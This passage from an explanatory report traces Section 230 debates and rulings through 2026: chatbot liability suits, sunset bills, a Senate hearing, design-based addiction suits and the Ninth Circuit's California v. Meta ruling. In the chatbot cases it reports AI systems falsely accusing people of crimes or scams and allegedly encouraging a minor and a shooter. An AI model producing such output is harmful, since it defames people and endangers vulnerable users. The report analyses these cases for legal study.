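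In June, Seeborg dismissed the *Bouck* suit anyway, under a 1998 law that bars certain securities-fraud claims under state law. He reasoned that if Meta had helped to create the false ads, the suit was about Meta's own false statements to investors, which that law covers. The argument that got the plaintiffs past Section 230 had therefore defeated their claim, which Goldman (2026) calls a familiar "switcheroo" in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. He also offers a broader reading of the March ruling, under which Section 230 covers text that a model copies word for word but not anything new that it writes.

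A service that uses AI keeps its protection for everything else. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), another judge in the same federal district held that Section 230 still protected X when it used AI to moderate users' posts.

Most of the prominent chatbot cases have depended on laws other than Section 230. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host's defamation suit over false statements by ChatGPT. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), the court thought ChatGPT's warnings meant that no reasonable person would take the output as fact, and it saw OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors as evidence that the company had not been negligent. OpenAI won under ordinary defamation law, so the court did not decide whether Section 230 would have protected the company.

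In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed claims over a minor's conversations with a chatbot to proceed. It held that the company plausibly had a duty to guard against foreseeable harm. A commentator told Fortune (2025) that the company had not raised Section 230, and took this as a sign that it doubted the defense would work. AI companies may also avoid the defense because they want to argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as their own expression, which is hard to reconcile with claiming that somebody else provided it.

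Starbuck's case against Google also went forward on ordinary defamation law. He alleges that Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, falsely accused him of sexual assault and tied him to a white supremacist. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the suit (Claims Journal, 2026). Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, and says he learned this from the chatbot. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before discovery.

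OpenAI has also relied on ordinary law in defending a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Goldberg told Congress that these defenses would remain after a sunset.

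When Baughman wrote in February 2026, no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to generative AI output, and the rulings since then have not done so. But those rulings are from trial courts, and a ruling about advertising tools does not settle Allen's question about an accurate answer with sources.

A court in Munich faced a version of that question without Section 230. Google's AI Overviews had falsely associated two publishers with scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other companies. The pages cited in the overviews did not make that connection. The court issued a temporary injunction in 2026 and treated the overview as Google's own content, unlike a list of search results, according to Techdirt. Google had argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The Munich court rejected that argument, whereas the Georgia court had given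 ChatGPT's warnings considerable weight. American courts may therefore treat AI output as the company's own speech and still differ from the Munich court on when the company is liable for it.

### Bills for and against protection

Matt Perault, who directed a technology policy center at the University of North Carolina, also thought Section 230 probably doesn't cover generative AI. But he drew the opposite conclusion from Goldberg's, telling Axios in 2024 that the technology needed new legislation "to thrive". He proposed extending Section 230 to generative AI in most cases, except possibly when a model invents something.

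The case for protecting AI output resembles the case for protecting message boards. A company cannot check every answer before a user reads it, and if it could be sued over any person its chatbot names, it may train the chatbot not to discuss people at all, even to state true things they would rather hide. Tummarello's figures on legal costs would apply to AI startups too. But an AI company builds the system that writes the answers, whereas AOL did not write the posts about Zeran. Baughman adds that the victim of an invented accusation has no human author to sue instead of the company.

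Denying protection to statements a chatbot made up would meet much of that objection. The builder could sue the company if its chatbot made up the arson story, but not if it accurately repeated a statement by someone else he could sue. These situations would be hard to tell apart early in a case. A judge can compare an answer with a page it cites, but tracing a statement to something in the training data could require expensive discovery.

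Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants Congress to rule out protection for chatbots. He told the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026 that users provide only a prompt, while the company designs the model, picks its training data and decides how to deploy it. The output is therefore "not third-party content", he said, as quoted in Roll Call's *Online liability shield still a lightning rod after 30 years*. His argument fits an AI developer better than it fits the hotel, and it does not quite address an accurate summary, where the company controls the system but someone else made the accusation.

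Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a broader rule in 2023. Their No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act would have removed protection whenever the conduct behind a claim "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by the service. The Congressional Research Service points out that this would cover services that use such AI as well as companies that provide it. If a forum used a language model to screen comments and the model missed a libel that a person wrote, the victim could argue that his claim involves the forum's use of AI. The forum might then lose protection for an ordinary user post because it had tried to moderate, which would bring back some of the problem with *Stratton Oakmont*. A narrower bill could remove protection only for the words or images that the service's own AI produced.

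A bill that removed Section 230 protection could also give victims a cause of action. States are making their own rules for chatbots, and Section 230 would override fewer of them if it doesn't cover chatbot output. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that by September 2026 technology companies were trying to word the state bills so that some of their key products would be exempt.

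## What became of the proposal, June 2024 to December 2026

The draft apparently never got past the May hearing, and that Congress ended in January 2025 without a vote on it in either chamber. McMorris Rodgers, who had not run for reelection, left the House that month. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, succeeded her as committee chair, and Pallone remained the senior Democrat. To revive the draft, Pallone would have needed a new Republican partner and probably a later sunset date, since fewer than 12 of the original 18 months remained. Section 230 remained in force after the proposed sunset date of December 31, 2025.

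### Two more sunset bills

Two weeks before that date, members introduced new sunset bills in both chambers. Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, sponsored the House bill, H.R. 6746, which would end Section 230 on December 31, 2026. In a press release, *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces the Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act* (2025), she objected mainly to (c)(2), which lets platforms remove anything they consider "otherwise objectionable". She wants to replace that phrase with "unlawful", much as Gosar had proposed. She expects lobbyists to block the change unless Congress has to renew the law or lose it.

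A sunset is an odd threat given Hageman's aim, since platforms would probably remove more lawful posts if Congress missed the deadline. She also wants Congress to debate Section 230 periodically, but a single end date forces only one debate, so each renewal would need its own end date.

Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, introduced the Senate bill, S. 3546, two days later. In May 2024, when the two led the Judiciary Committee, Communications Daily reported that the committee was considering a parallel effort to the House draft. Their bill would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, whereas the House draft set a fixed date. Congress would therefore have the full two years to negotiate a replacement, however long the bill took to pass.

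The Senate bill also started with more support. Five Republicans and five Democrats sponsored it, including Chuck Grassley, the Judiciary Committee's chair. But their statements in *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025) suggest they would struggle to agree on a replacement. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wants to stop platforms from censoring conservatives, while Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, wants to protect people from misinformation. A platform that did more about misinformation would probably draw more complaints like Blackburn's.

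The sponsors also differ on whether they want a replacement. Blumenthal described the bill as a demand that companies "negotiate sensible reforms now" or lose their immunity for good, while Graham simply welcomed support for repeal. McMorris Rodgers and Pallone had also left it unclear whether they wanted a replacement when they proposed their own draft.

By early December 2026, neither bill had become law. The sunset date in Hageman's bill was less than four weeks away, too soon for Congress to write a replacement even if it passed the bill immediately. Both bills will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027. California's Assembly Resolution 117 also urges Congress to adopt a two-year sunset, but it does not bind Congress.

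### The Senate hearing of March 18, 2026

The Senate Commerce Committee marked Section 230's thirtieth anniversary with a hearing. Senators of both parties largely rejected a repeal or sunset, according to Cristiano Lima-Strong in *Senate Commerce Hearing on 30 Years of Section 230* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). He also saw little sign of agreement on any smaller change.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, had once called for total repeal. He now feared that a repeal or sunset would lead platforms "to engage in more censorship, to protect themselves from litigation". The same incentive would lead a small review site to delete a true review after one angry email. Cruz still accuses large platforms of silencing conservatives.

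Brian Schatz of Hawaii, the senior Democrat at the hearing, objected to treating Section 230 as untouchable. He called it an ordinary federal statute, "not one of the 10 Commandments", and Cruz enthusiastically agreed. Schatz pointed out that Congress reauthorizes the Federal Aviation Administration every five years, although flying has changed much less than the internet. The comparison is a good argument for reviewing old laws, but it is less reassuring about a sunset, because Congress has often missed its aviation deadlines and passed short extensions. Schatz was promoting a bipartisan bill to amend Section 230, the Internet PACT Act.

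Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer who directs platform regulation work at Stanford, said she had yet to see a better alternative to Section 230. She argued that the First Amendment would not be enough to make platforms defend lawful posts. She cited laws that already make platforms respond to complaints, such as the DMCA, a US copyright law. Platforms receive huge numbers of false complaints under these laws, including some from governments and from companies trying to hurt competitors, and often find it easiest to comply. This experience is better evidence than the predictions witnesses offered in 2024, although copyright complaints may not be typical of complaints about libel or harassment.

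Keller also described Veoh, a video site like YouTube that faced similar lawsuits and won, but went bankrupt in the process. Veoh's case was about copyright, which Section 230 has never covered. It shows that legal costs can ruin a company even when it wins in court, but not how often Section 230 prevents this.

Instead of a repeal, Keller recommended a strong federal privacy law and rules that would let users choose other companies' software to filter what they see. Nadine Farid Johnson, policy director of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, similarly wanted Congress to limit the data platforms collect and sell, protect researchers from being sued for studying platforms, and let users take their data and contacts to a rival service. She preferred separate laws, but said that if Congress did amend Section 230, it should limit the law's protection to platforms that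 met such requirements.

Her condition would give Congress some of the leverage that a sunset was supposed to provide, without the risk that the whole law would lapse. But a forum that broke a privacy rule might lose its defense to an unrelated libel suit. Congress would also have to decide whether a volunteer forum must meet the same requirements as Facebook. Neither witness's main proposals would help someone like Herrick get his case heard.

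### The narrower bills that moved

Congress has made more progress with laws about particular harms, the approach Obernolte favored in 2024. Cruz's main example at the hearing was the Take It Down Act, which he led with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. It bans sharing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gives victims a way to have them removed. ITIF had proposed a similar ban as an alternative to the sunset. Congress passed the act without amending Section 230. Its removal process could attract some of the false complaints Keller described, but a platform can often judge an intimate image more easily than a disputed restaurant review.

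In August 2026 a Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act. The House had passed its own bill, so the two chambers still had to settle their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Blumenthal leads the Senate bill and also sponsors the Senate bill to sunset Section 230, so he evidently did not want to wait for the larger debate over the sunset. In September the Commerce Committee approved Cruz's bill against "jawboning", or government pressure on companies to suppress speech, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict 'jawboning' advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026).

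Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that senators were still hoping in mid-November to attach online safety bills to the annual defense bill. Because the defense bill has its own deadline, it gives members a way to pass such measures without threatening to end Section 230.

### Suits over how platforms are built

While Congress debated, courts were allowing more lawsuits to proceed despite Section 230. Many of the plaintiffs blame their injuries on a platform's design rather than on any particular post, as in the 2021 case over Snapchat's speed filter. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia went further and held that Section 230 does not protect TikTok's recommendations, because they are TikTok's own expression. The case concerned a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a "blackout challenge" that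 TikTok had recommended to her. The Supreme Court had avoided deciding in *Gonzalez* whether Section 230 protects recommendations.

In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for features that had allegedly addicted a child and harmed her mental health. The next month the highest court in Massachusetts let the state sue Meta over Instagram. Mealey's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026) reports the court's reasoning that the alleged harm came from how Instagram works rather than from what its users post. On this view, Section 230 applies only to claims about both the act of publishing and the content published. The Fourth Circuit had said something similar in 2022.

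A blog post, *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*, objects that the challenged features are ways of presenting users' posts, so a suit over them is still a suit over publishing. Separating a feature from the posts is hard with a feed, because a feed with nothing interesting in it wouldn't be addictive. It is easier with Snapchat's filter, which could be dangerous whatever the user posted. Some features will fall in between, and companies won't know in advance which of them Section 230 covers.

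These rulings have not helped everyone who blames an app's design. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred such claims against Grindr by a man whom the app had matched with adults when he was 15. The rulings have changed even less for ordinary libel suits over users' posts, such as one by the builder over the reader's comment.

### *California v. Meta*

On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit issued the ruling with the broadest effect on litigation costs, *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026). State attorneys general, school districts and families had sued social media companies, alleging that the companies had addicted children. A trial judge held that Section 230 barred some of their claims but let others continue. Meta and TikTok appealed immediately.

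A defendant in federal court usually cannot appeal until the case ends. A narrow exception covers rights that a trial would destroy, such as the immunity that can spare government officials from the trial itself. Meta argued that Section 230 gives online services the same kind of immunity from suit. The three judges unanimously held that it provides only a defense to liability, which a company can still raise on appeal after a trial.

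Meta's best textual argument came from subsection (e)(3), which says that "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under inconsistent state laws. If Section 230 only prevented liability, the first half of that phrase would seem unnecessary. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen answered that the first half might refer to suits for a court order instead of money, or that Congress might have repeated itself. She also cited an antitrust law in which Congress expressly protected defendants from "the cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial". Section 230 contains nothing so explicit, which supports her reading better than the suggestion that Congress repeated itself.

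The court did not decide whether Section 230 covers the plaintiffs' claims, and the companies can raise the defense again later. Fox Business's *Meta, other companies must face thousands of lawsuits* (Mion, 2026) wrongly says the judges rejected that defense. Meanwhile, more than 3,000 federal lawsuits can go forward, according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026).

Suppose the builder sues the newspaper in a federal court in California, claiming that an editor added the arson line to the reader's comment. The newspaper can still ask the judge to dismiss the case at the start, and if she does, nothing has changed. If she refuses, the newspaper must now go through discovery and perhaps a trial before it can appeal, unless she gives it special permission to appeal sooner. By Engine's estimates, that could cost the newspaper several times as much as an early dismissal, even if the appeals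 court eventually finds that Section 230 protected it.

Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), argues that the whole point of Section 230 is to end bad cases early. Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, makes a similar argument in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*. She expects small services to delete lawful posts to avoid years in court. She also quotes the Roommates.com decision, where a larger panel of the same court wrote that Section 230 must protect websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". Nguyen cited that decision several times without addressing this sentence. The sentence was not about the timing of appeals, but she should have explained why it did not matter.

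The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs, welcomed the ruling. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) argues that immediate appeals let companies delay discovery, the stage that Leary and Franks wanted more plaintiffs to reach. Repeated appeals also make a case slower and more expensive for the plaintiff, who may have less money than the platform.

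Masnick's headline overstates the change. A judge can still dismiss a case at the start. Companies have lost the argument that they can appeal immediately if the judge refuses, but the Ninth Circuit had never held that they could, and the only other federal appeals court to decide the question had ruled in 2016 that they could not.

A second ruling makes the loss more serious for small services. EFF points out that in 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that defendants who lose an anti-SLAPP motion cannot appeal immediately either. The anti-SLAPP laws Goldberg was counting on can still end weak cases early, but a small site in California now depends more on the first judge ruling correctly.

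The Supreme Court has mostly stayed out of these disputes. In November 2025 it left in place a ruling that protected Amazon from a suit over false claims in other sellers' product descriptions (Robertson 2025, *US Supreme Court leaves intact Section 230 immunity for false e-commerce listings*). In May 2026 it declined to hear a case in which the Ninth Circuit had protected X from several claims over child sexual abuse material that allegedly stayed on the platform. In August, Meta asked the Court to review the Massachusetts decision and another from Nevada, and to decide how far Section 230 protects a platform's design.
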